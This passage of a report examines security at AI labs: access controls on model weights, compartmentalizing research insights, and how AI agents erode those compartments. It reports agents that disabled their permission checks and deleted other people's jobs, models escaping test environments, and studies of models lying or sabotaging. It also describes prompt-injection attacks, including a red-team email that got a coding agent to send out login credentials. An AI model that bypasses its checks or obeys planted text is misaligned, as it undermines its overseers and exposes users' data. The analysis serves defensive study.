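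If these three methods covered nearly all the work, a lab might need only a handful of people with full read access at any one time. Under the assumptions of the fifty-employee calculation, cutting the number of people with read access from 300 to five would reduce the chance of a leak from almost certain to about 10 per cent. The five would have to include the administrators of the secure servers, who are easy to forget because they don't do research.

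### What Anthropic says it does

The February *Risk Report* lists ten controls on model weights. Four of them concern who can get access:

- A second employee has to approve each request.
- Staff log in with hardware security keys.
- Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

Two more controls restrict the movement of weights, one by capping outbound bandwidth and the other by blocking attempts to write weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Another rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations, so a stolen token shouldn't work on an attacker's own machine. The last three are network segmentation, central monitoring, and a rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices.

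Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an approval step in which the employee authenticates with a physical key and gives a reason, a second person authorises the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically.

If an intruder controls the laptop of someone who sometimes needs the weights, the intruder has an approved device in an approved place, and its owner will touch the security key when prompted. The main obstacles left are the second person whose approval is needed, the bandwidth cap, the monitoring and the ban on unapproved software. The second person helps only if they know enough about the work to question a plausible request. The cap may be the strongest of the four because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but in May 2025 Anthropic called its version preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time"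 that removing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult.

Anthropic also said in 2025 that it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. CISA's red teams often got through at such points, so the number of exceptions may matter as much as the number of controls. Anthropic says outside specialists simulate attacks on its systems, but its description of the controls doesn't include how far they got.

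The second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists the same ten controls, according to a security blogger's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic removed caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. Hiding the caveats from attackers is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from learning what those controls' limits are.

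#### Whom the protections leave out

Anthropic designed these protections for criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. The February report lists three kinds of attacker as out of scope: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines the last group as insiders who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that these controls would stop a patient state intruder, the main reason to assume a breach.

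Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company excluded the insiders. The protections were meant to keep large numbers of people from getting a model that would help them make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic thought those people were more likely to trick the public model into helping than to steal the weights, and that a few employees capable of theft didn't change the risk much. That argument is fair for amateur weapon-makers, but it doesn't cover a government that wants the model for itself.

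The same policy recommends far stronger security across the industry once AI can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Security should then be roughly at RAND's SL4, and even malicious insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, shouldn't be able to use that access to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone. In its roadmap, it calls it plausible that AI could reach this stage as soon as early 2027, but it aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

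ai.rud.is reports Anthropic's view that no frontier developer can yet stop the excluded attackers, and that stopping them is getting harder. New computing sites come online at providers with uneven security. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as labs make it harder to misuse or imitate their models through the ordinary service.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described similar controls in June 2024. It required several people to approve access to the storage for its research models' weights, and its research environment could send traffic only to a set list of internet addresses. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 instead matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommended about SL2 for a model that could significantly help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and about SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

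These documents are hard to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic described the controls an intruder would face, while Google DeepMind set a standard for how strong the defence should be. Readers can't tell from them whether the controls are sufficient or whether Google DeepMind has met its standard. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents also don't include the number of people who can read the weights.

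### Do cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

In May 2025, the month it first applied these protections to a model, Anthropic began excluding all sophisticated insiders from their scope. Until then, according to its page of policy updates, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the policy, Anthropic still promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but it didn't specify whether an insider had to work for the company.

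This led to a public dispute in November 2025, when Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in hosting Claude. An outside critic argued that an executive at one of these companies could order staff to take a server running Claude and read the weights from its memory. All three have their own AI businesses, so this would be corporate espionage, which Anthropic had promised to withstand. The critic took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff and concluded that the company was probably breaking its policy. He thought such a theft unlikely, with perhaps a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

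Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud, without exception. Another employee argued that "insider" naturally includes people at partner companies who have authorised access to the weights. He thought that data-centre workers with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights were still in scope, and that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he said he didn't know all the details. He also doubted that any of these companies would try to steal the weights. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that its own operators can't log in and read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have many other ways in.

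The policy's wording doesn't fully support either side. It refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could include a technician who replaces faulty parts. The Anthropic employee said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and couldn't explain why the wording was different. The critic estimated that the broader reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the protections, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. The employee didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. The February 2026 definition keeps the phrase about systems and doesn't mention cloud companies.

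When working out a blast radius, it matters little who employs the people who can get the weights out of a machine, because the weights are exposed if any of them is bribed or hacked. Anthropic requires its partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including separation from other customers, audit logs, access approvals and defences against their own insiders. These controls would hinder a technician acting alone, but would do less against executives who also control the logs and approvals.

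Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, which holds the key and runs only code that someone trusted has signed. Nevo found experts across the industry enthusiastic about it in 2024, and RAND included it at SL4. He also warned that the only AI chip that then supported it, Nvidia's H100, wasn't designed to resist physical attacks, and that the lab would still have to trust whoever signs the code. The 2024 version would therefore have protected the weights better against a cloud administrator with a login than against attackers with physical access to the server.

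### The stolen key that opened the model but not the weights

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that contractors at data-labeling vendors were using its models without permission. A few of them had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send queries to a model. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those it gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the flaw the same day, The Next Web reports. Nobody took weights or customer data or got into the company's core networks.

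The key let the contractors query the model but not read its weights. Nothing suggests that they wanted the weights, so the incident wasn't much of a test of Anthropic's guards, but it does illustrate why an interface is a good kind of boundary. The service returns only text, and no request to it would have sent back the weights file. An attacker who wanted the weights would have needed a separate flaw in the serving software or a different account.

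Detection worked less well. An outsider raised the alarm, as the State Department did when Storm-0558 read its email. Anthropic's February report had also left the human-feedback platforms out of its risk assessment, and a lab can't reduce the access of people it has overlooked.

An intruder can also take some of a model's value by querying it. In distillation, someone trains another model to imitate the original's answers. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they make the imitating model clearly better at high-risk tasks. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks means about 30 an hour, which a simple program could manage if nothing limited the key's use. Nevo expected companies to watch internal queries less closely than public ones, so an intruder inside a lab's network might be able to go much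 faster. When RAND asked experts whether someone could reconstruct the weights themselves through queries, their answers ranged from "trivial" to "mathematically impossible".

Still, the contractors lost access to Mythos Preview as soon as Anthropic revoked the key. If they had copied the weights, they could have kept running the model indefinitely, without filters or monitoring.

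## Can an AI lab divide up its research secrets?

An output limit of 100 bits a second is low enough to protect weights, but an intruder could still take a page of research notes in about four minutes. Algorithmic insights need different protection, and the main candidate is to limit how many people and machines hold each one.

### Why insights are harder to confine than weights

Weights can stay on a few servers, but a training method may exist at once as code, a design document, a chat thread and its developers' memories. A thief can steal the code or the document, or get a developer to talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't count on its best ideas being hard to steal.

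A lab keeps producing new insights, and often nobody recognises their value at first. A researcher might try an odd training schedule on Monday, mention it in an open chat channel on Tuesday and learn three weeks later that it cuts computing by a tenth. By the time someone puts the idea in a compartment, the chat, code and first results are already outside it. Failed experiments are also worth stealing, because a rival can avoid repeating them, but few people would think to restrict them. An intruder who reads everyday messages for a year can therefore collect ideas before the lab has decided to protect them.

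### How RAND studied the problem

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study of these secrets in July 2026. It draws on published research and on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended while ten more contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Nearly all of the 20 participants specialised in some branch of security, and only one was an expert in AI research. This is a weakness because AI researchers know most about how finely a lab can divide its work before the work suffers.

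The experts answered yes or no to whether each kind of attack was feasible for attackers from OC1 to OC5, and whether defences could reduce the risk. The team converted the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5, so a high score may mean that many experts thought an attack was possible, even if none thought it was easy. The team then compared the attack and defence scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them, so outsiders can't check how far the experts agreed.

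The study lists 44 attack methods, of which 38 come from RAND's 2024 work on weights. The other six are specific to insights:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a microphone or camera inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation
- getting them from former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

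Network segmentation does little against the first five. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, hired testers tried to get sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking around, and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. The RAND experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

The experts in the study strongly agreed that a lab has to compartmentalize its insights, and the study treats this as the central principle of insight security. The finding rests on their judgment, and nobody in the study divided up a real lab's research and measured what a red team could still take.

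### From informal habits to separate buildings

Each insight security level is meant to stop attackers at the OC level with the same number. It includes the measures from the levels below, along with RAND's protections for weights at that level. ISL1 covers basic security and has no compartments.

At ISL2, managers apply need-to-know informally, sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3, the lab defines its compartments in writing and gives each one a codeword, an access list and its own confidentiality agreement. The login system enforces the lists, and software monitors transfers between compartments.

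At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the lab removes as many shared databases and services as it can. The operating system tags files that contain secrets, along with any copies, and stops them from going to unapproved places. At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments have separate staff, isolated buildings and different suppliers. Nobody works on insights from home, and some staff may have to live on site.

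Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, for training models with much less computing than competitors need. Dr. Chen wants to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data. At ISL3 and above, her team's codeword is SUMMIT and the recipe team's is ALPINE.

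| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What an intruder on her account gets |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | The full recipe, pasted into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe, as would an intruder on any other account in the channel |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, from the other team's files | The recipe and every other team's insights |
| ISL2 | A summary of how the recipe responds to different data, agreed between managers | Her own team's material and the summary |
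| ISL3 | A similar summary with the techniques removed, sent through a monitored channel | SUMMIT's material and the summary; a run of requests to other compartments sets off an alert |
| ISL4 | The summary, after two ALPINE staff approve it, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy | The same, even if the intruder controls every SUMMIT server |
| ISL5 | The summary, carried over by hand on a storage device after a security officer reviews it | The same, with no network path to ALPINE |

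The intruder gets almost the same material from her account at ISL2 and every level above it. The higher levels mostly make it harder to get from there to ALPINE, and easier to trace a leak. At ISL2, a convincing message from her account might persuade the other team's leader to send the full recipe. At ISL4, the intruder would have to deceive two people, and the marked copy could identify the account if the material turned up elsewhere.

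The example covers a single request, but a persistent intruder would see all of them. If nine other compartments each sent her team one summary a quarter, the intruder would have 72 summaries after two years, plus everything SUMMIT produced in that time. Several summaries of how one recipe behaves could reveal much about how it works. The example also depends on Dr. Chen being able to do her job with only a summary. If she can't, she has to join ALPINE, and her account then gives access to both compartments.

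### Does an attacker's cost grow with each compartment?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that at ISL5 the attacker's cost "scales with the number of compartments", because each one requires a separate operation to recruit someone or get into a building. If a lab had ten compartments and each operation cost $2 million, an invented figure, taking everything would cost $20 million. That is twice the largest budget for an OC4 operation, but only 2 per cent of the largest for OC5.

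The risk of detection could make the attacker's difficulty rise faster than this. If each operation has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, and one exposure alerts the whole lab, the attacker has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten operations.

But the attacker's total cost stops rising with the number of compartments once it is cheaper to compromise one person, room or machine that spans them all. If that costs *e*, the attacker pays the smaller of *nc* and *e*. If *e* is $6 million, the lab gains nothing on this measure from having more than three compartments. To raise the attacker's cost further, it would have to protect or remove whatever spans them.

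An attacker may also want the contents of only one compartment. If most of the lab's advantage comes from the ALPINE recipe, stealing it costs $2 million whether the lab has five other compartments or 50. The claim therefore holds for an attacker who wants all of a lab's knowledge, if no person or system connects the compartments. ISL5 is designed to meet that condition with separate staff and suppliers, but lower levels aren't.

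### Who still sees everything?

Executives decide which methods go into the next model and which projects get more chips. They can do much of this from results, such as how much computing a method saves, without learning how the method works. But they are likely to ask, and their meetings then bring together secrets from different compartments, where a single microphone can pick up everything discussed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that several former employees weren't surprised, and that staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

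Training a frontier model also brings the secrets together, because the lab wants its best architecture, data and training methods in the same model. Code from many compartments therefore has to run on the same cluster. One ISL3 measure, "just-in-time coalescing", has the build system assemble the sensitive parts only when a job needs them and remove them or restrict access afterwards. Like just-in-time access, this is less effective against an intruder who can wait. The full set still exists while the job runs, which can take weeks or months for a large model, and the engineers who repair a crashed run may need to see it. Separate encryption keys don't solve this, because the cluster needs the decrypted code.

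Researchers who combine ideas from different compartments create more connections between them. Ten compartments make 45 pairs, and any pair could produce a good idea. Nine people who each work in two compartments are enough to link all ten in a chain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ISL5 ban on shared staff "particularly challenging" for AI research for this reason. They also warn that AI assistants with access to every team's code can carry secrets across compartments. Their experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity.

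### What former employees and finished models reveal

A researcher who leaves the lab still knows what she learned there, just as the engineer in the earlier example still knew about HERON after moving to QUARTZ. ISL2 includes a formal exit procedure and a reminder of her confidentiality agreement, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not recognise that something they know is a trade secret.

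Smaller compartments reduce what each leaver knows, but they can't keep a method secret for long if staff turnover is high. If 15 per cent of researchers leave each year, independently of one another, a compartment of ten has an 80 per cent chance of losing at least one person who knows the method within a year. Most leavers may never tell anyone, but the lab has to rely on their discretion.

At ISL5, no one can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at the same time, but someone can still work in four of them one after another. The study suggests cooling-off periods between some of these moves. A one-year delay would help protect ideas that go out of date quickly, but would do little for those that stay valuable for several years.

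Weights can also reveal insights. Anyone who copies them can work out much of the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. The weights reveal less about how the lab chose its training data, and almost nothing about failed experiments. A lab that keeps its architecture in a strict compartment but protects its weights poorly can therefore lose both. This is one reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to secure the weights to an appropriate level before adding measures for insights.

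Compartments can protect some secrets only until the lab releases a model that reveals them. Competitors could see from released models that training a model to reason at length before answering was worthwhile. Outsiders can also infer parts of a model's architecture from its speed and test results, and researchers have extracted one component of OpenAI's models, the embedding matrix, through ordinary queries.

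### What do labs say they do?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described his company's approach on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. Anthropic called architectural innovations that make training more efficient "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as owning more chips. It told staff about a multiplier only if they needed to know, so very few people could leak all of the multipliers, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this to what intelligence agencies and resistance cells do, and urged other AI companies to do the same.

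He said that some of the secrets were as short as a one-line equation. He added that if a company has 1,000 people and everyone knows every secret, "I guarantee you have a spy", and a leaker too. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of leaking, such a company would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one leaker, by the same arithmetic as Nevo's fifty-employee example.

Anthropic had introduced these measures only a few months earlier, and Amodei claimed only that they made a leak harder. He also conceded that a state could steal the company's weights if it made this a top priority. An intruder who compromised anyone in the very small group who knew every multiplier could still learn the whole set.

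Calvin French-Owen, who according to TechSpot worked as an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote a blog post about his time there after he left. Gizmodo reports from his account that OpenAI kept information in separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, which resembles ISL2 with some of the technical enforcement of ISL3. OpenAI has also used "information tenting", which restricts discussion of a project to people admitted to it. Yet French-Owen regularly read news stories about things that these divisions had kept from him and that OpenAI hadn't yet announced to its own staff, because someone who knew had talked to a journalist.

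Staff at AI companies seem to be more careful with some secrets than with others. *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an outsider's frequent conversations with these staff. The outsider hears a reasonable amount that isn't widely known but isn't an important commercial secret. The staff want to keep this person informed without breaking their employers' trust. A spy could push for more in the same kind of friendly conversation, and the staff might not notice the difference.

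By late 2026 the companies were treating espionage as a larger threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information, Abdullahi (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*. The hires suggest that the labs want the skills to run a stricter system, and the dismissals show that OpenAI was prepared to punish what it saw as breaches. An outsider can't tell from either how many people at each company know its most valuable methods.

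Labs also have to decide what to show outsiders. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. Such control can keep a secret out of a public report, but the evaluators still have it in their notes and on their own computers. An intruder may find those computers easier to break into than the lab's.

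## What happens to compartments when AI agents work across the whole lab?

A lab's own AI agents often have access to far more than the lab chooses to show an outside evaluator. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools to read files, run code and send messages. If a researcher asks an agent why last night's training run slowed down, it might read the run's logs, search four other teams' code and a month of chat, and submit test jobs to the cluster. The agent needs access to several compartments to do this, as a person would.

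### How much agents can reach

Agents now do much of the work at Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In one of its tests, a model must find the root causes of problems that staff have already solved, excluding those that an earlier model handled reliably. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that an unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent, and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff completely would score about 85 per cent.

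These figures measure agents' work rather than their access, and an agent could write a lot of code inside one compartment. But agents' access has grown too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants that access routinely because its developers get more done that way. In February 2026, Anthropic was already using one model for research, model training and security, both with and without a person operating it.

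Outsiders don't know exactly which systems these agents can open. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and listed this among the questions the company hadn't fully answered.

An agent that reads many repositories and submits cluster jobs has the kind of access that Snowden had as an administrator and Ames had as a reviewer of every Soviet case. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that a model with privileged access poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from a human insider's, and that most official insider-threat rules do not cover it because they refer to "a person". Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which models lied or sabotaged work, and they accept that models may not behave this way in ordinary use.

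Compartments can fail even if the AI agents behave well, because an intruder who takes control of an agent gets whatever that agent can open. In the ten-compartment model, an intruder who starts in an ordinary compartment reaches a third of the others on average before the defenders expel them. That average rises to 40 per cent if one intrusion in ten gives control of an agent that can read everything, and to 67 per cent if half do.

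### An agent with its user's permissions

The easiest way to set up an agent is to run it under its user's login, which lets it open everything the user can. People use only a small part of their access on any one task, but an agent looking for an answer may search all of it. For example, a manager who oversees eight compartments might ask an agent for a briefing for one of the teams. The agent could include useful material from the other seven, and the manager might send the briefing on without recognising where each point came from.

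Programmers have known about a version of this problem since at least 1988, when Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a folder containing billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for such a program, which uses rights it holds for its own purposes to serve someone else's.

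An incident in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report illustrates how broad access makes an ordinary mistake worse. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, the agent was following old instructions when it started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

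Whatever the reason, the mistake spread because the agent could delete other jobs on the cluster. If it had been allowed to delete only its own task's jobs, the same command would have returned an error. The damage was easy to see because jobs disappeared. If an agent had used the same access to copy other people's work, it would have been harder to notice, since everything would still have been in place.

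Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. thezvi thought that any particular mistake this basic was unlikely, but that with so many possible, one was bound to happen. Since nobody can list them all, this is a good argument for limiting an agent's rights in advance.

### Text that steers the agent

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them alongside or instead of its user's request. It works because a model receives the request and the material as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow.

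An intruder can use prompt injection to affect a compartment they can't open. For example, an intruder in SUMMIT may have no access to ALPINE, but ALPINE's agents probably read the lab-wide chat and the shared code library, and the intruder can write to both. Bell and LaPadula's read rule doesn't prevent this, because it lets a program with access to a compartment read unrestricted files too. Their write rule would stop an agent from copying ALPINE material anywhere the intruder could read it, but ordinary office software doesn't enforce it.

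Anthropic noticed this problem after an internal exercise. Staff had posted a working attack prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack.

Models have become fairly good at resisting planted text. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time. Attackers who could make 100 attempts and adapt them succeeded 5 to 6 per cent of the time. A patient intruder can try that often and on more than one agent. If the intruder had a 5 per cent chance against each of ten agents, and the results were independent, the chance of steering at least one would be about 40 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a benchmark can't include every trick that a state attacker knows.

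The model has far fewer signs of an attack when the instructions come through its own user. In February 2026 a member of Anthropic's red team persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud login details to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could open and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

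Those limits also have gaps. An outsider found that a planted file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The outbound rules allowed the transfer because Cowork can't run without contacting that service. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the session's own credential. A lab wiki or code store that every compartment can write to leaves a similar gap, because it is an approved destination that the intruder can also read.

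### Indexes and memories that join projects

Agents often find documents through a search index, which holds a copy of each passage along with numbers that represent its meaning. A single index for all of a lab's compartments is another shared administrative system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want compartments to reduce the number of places where insights are stored, but this index adds a place that holds copies of them all. An agent searching it for one team can return passages from another team's compartment.

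An agent's memory can have the same effect without a shared index. On Monday an agent helps the ALPINE team and saves a note about which settings worked. On Tuesday it helps someone in SUMMIT, loads its notes and recommends those settings, even though no one attacked it or asked for ALPINE's secrets. Training a model on the lab's internal code creates a longer-lasting memory. Each copy of the model then brings some of what it learned to every user, including those removed from ALPINE's access list. Pistillo and colleagues note that US defence data has reportedly been used for this kind of further training.

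A single successful injection can keep affecting an agent if the intruder's instruction is saved in its memory, because the agent reloads that instruction each time it starts. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more notes and files between sessions.

Clearing an agent's memory between tasks could greatly reduce how much an intruder sees. As a rough example, suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks, each of which gives it access to three of the lab's 300 repositories, chosen at random. If the intruder's instruction stays in the agent's memory throughout, the intruder can expect to see 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, of the repositories. If the agent starts every task with an empty memory, the intruder has to break in again each time, much as they would for each project with a new access list. If each new injection has a 5 per cent chance of working, the expected share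 falls to about 5 per cent, even though the agent's permissions are the same.

### A separate identity for each task

A lab can limit all three routes by giving an agent its own identity and a credential for one task. The sensible rule is that the agent may open only what both the user and the task allow:

access(agent) = access(user) ∩ access(task).

The manager has access to eight compartments, but the briefing task covers only one, so the agent gets access to that one. Its credential expires when it finishes. The lab can cut off an agent that misbehaves without locking out the manager, and can tell from its records which of them opened what.

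Claude Cowork already works partly like this. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, and the machine receives a token for that session that has narrower access and can be revoked separately. Anthropic hasn't decided whether agents in general should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users, and thinks the answer may be a mixture.

When one agent starts another, the new agent should receive no more access than its task needs, and never more than the first agent has. The first agent should also treat the new agent's answers with caution. An agent that has read planted instructions may pass them on, and the receiving agent may trust them more when they come from another agent than when they come from a web page or an email.

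Someone still has to decide what access each task requires. This is easy for a bug in one repository, but for "find out why training slowed down" it may be impossible to know at the start. The agent can ask for more access as it works, but Anthropic concluded that users paid less attention to permission prompts as they saw more of them. It found that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, though that number alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. Anthropic then put the agent inside a fixed boundary where it could work without asking, which reduced the number of prompts by 84 per cent.

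Narrowing access across a whole company takes much more work than writing a rule. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, partly because its use of agents had outgrown its usual access controls. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, required internal services to prove their identity to each other, and retired some services that teams had shared. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic didn't publish how many accounts lost access, so outsiders can't estimate how much less damage a compromised agent could now do.

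### Search that respects the reader's permissions

A search tool can check the access list before it gives the agent a passage, or it can give the agent everything and instruct it to keep secrets. Only the first is a real barrier, because planted text can make the agent ignore an instruction, but the agent can't reveal a passage it never received. The check has to use current lists. If the index updates its permissions once a week, someone who left ALPINE on Monday can still search its documents until the next update.

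Titles and summaries need the same protection as the documents they describe. Hanssen learned a lot from description fields that the FBI had left open on restricted files, and an agent's one-line summary of a restricted experiment could reveal as much.

Group chats raise a further difficulty because the agent has many readers at once. The Defense Department requires everyone in a meeting to have access to every program under discussion, and the same rule could work here. An agent that posts in a channel with 30 members should use only documents that all 30 may read. This makes it less helpful in large channels, and staff will be tempted to ask it the same question in private and paste the answer into the channel.

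### Tracking where data may flow

Permissions control what an agent can open, but not what it does with the contents. Some newer designs track the data as well. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It splits the agent into two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. The second reads the documents and extracts the facts the program needs, but has no tools and can't add steps.

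A researcher might ask a CaMeL agent to summarise last week's ALPINE results and post the summary in the team's channel. The first model writes a program that finds the results, summarises them and posts the summary. The second model reads the results. If one file contains a planted instruction to send everything to another address, the instruction can't add that step to the program. The software that runs the program also labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers. Before posting, it compares the permitted readers with the channel's members and refuses to post if they don't match.

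Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks. It completed 77 per cent of them while guaranteeing that its security rules held, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. That drop is modest given the guarantee, but planted text can still make a summary false, and CaMeL can leak information indirectly, for instance through how long a step takes. Someone also has to write the rules about who may receive what.

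The loss could be larger in a research lab. CaMeL's first model must plan the steps before any document is read, which suits a request to post a summary. Debugging is harder to plan in advance because each log determines where to look next, and AgentDojo contains few tasks of that kind.

Researchers at Microsoft took a related approach later in 2025 with FIDES, which labels data by both secrecy and trustworthiness and uses fixed rules to decide which actions the agent may take. The secrecy labels follow the same logic as Bell and LaPadula's. A note that draws on two compartments belongs to both, so

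*C*(note) = *C*(source 1) ∪ *C*(source 2).

If the lab applies this rule strictly, an agent's work soon becomes hard to share. Suppose ALPINE and SUMMIT have ten members each and two people belong to both. Only those two can read a note that draws on both compartments. When an agent consults all ten compartments, almost nobody can read its notes. The lab then needs a person or program with the authority to remove labels, who becomes as attractive a target for an intruder as the "trusted subjects" in the 1976 model.

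### Do agents erase compartments?

One view is that compartments will break down, whatever the rules say. Agents are most useful when they can connect one team's problem with another team's solution, and compartments exist to prevent that. A team whose agent can search the whole lab will probably work faster than one whose agent can't, so managers will keep asking for exceptions. Recent incidents also support this view, because several began with a setting that nobody had checked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models got into real computer systems during security tests. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely been relying on that one layer of defence.

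The opposing view is that a lab can confine an agent more strictly than an employee. Dr. Chen can't forget ALPINE's recipe when she returns to SUMMIT, and she may mention it over lunch. A lab can run separate copies of a model for ALPINE and SUMMIT, give them no shared memory or way to communicate, and delete both at the end of the day. It can also decide exactly which files each copy opens. Few researchers would accept a job with such tight restrictions.

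Some evidence supports this view too. Across its products, Anthropic found that widely used isolation software had held up, and that the failures were in components it had built itself. But those products mostly give an agent one user's files, and containing an agent there is easier than in a lab where hundreds of projects depend on one another. Anthropic has also seen its models get out of a test environment to finish a task, so a lab can't assume that a boundary will hold just because the agent has no hostile purpose.

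Labs can technically keep AI agents within compartments, but they may choose not to because restricting agents would slow their work so much. They can make this choice separately for each job. Most coding tasks need only a few repositories, so an agent with a narrow credential can do them. Agents that repair crashed training runs are harder to restrict, since a repair can require access to many compartments' code at once. A lab that relies on people for these repairs has to trust the same few engineers for years, but it could start a new copy of an agent for each repair, block its outbound traffic and erase its memory afterwards. An intruder who steered one repair would then have to start again at the next.

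## What does compartmentalization cost in research speed?

A lab can erase an agent's memory and start a new copy for the next job, but its researchers have to work under their restrictions every day. Some of the time they lose is easy to count. Suppose Dr. Chen, RAND's fictional researcher, needs something from another compartment twice a month and wastes half the time she spends waiting. If each request takes one working day, she loses about 5 per cent of her working month. If each takes a week, as it might with ISL5's hand-carried transfers, she loses 24 per cent.

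Compartmentalization makes duplicated work harder to notice. For example, one team might find that a training schedule fails, and another team might spend a month learning the same thing because the first team told nobody outside its compartment. A shared register of failed experiments would prevent this, but an intruder in any compartment could then read every team's entries.

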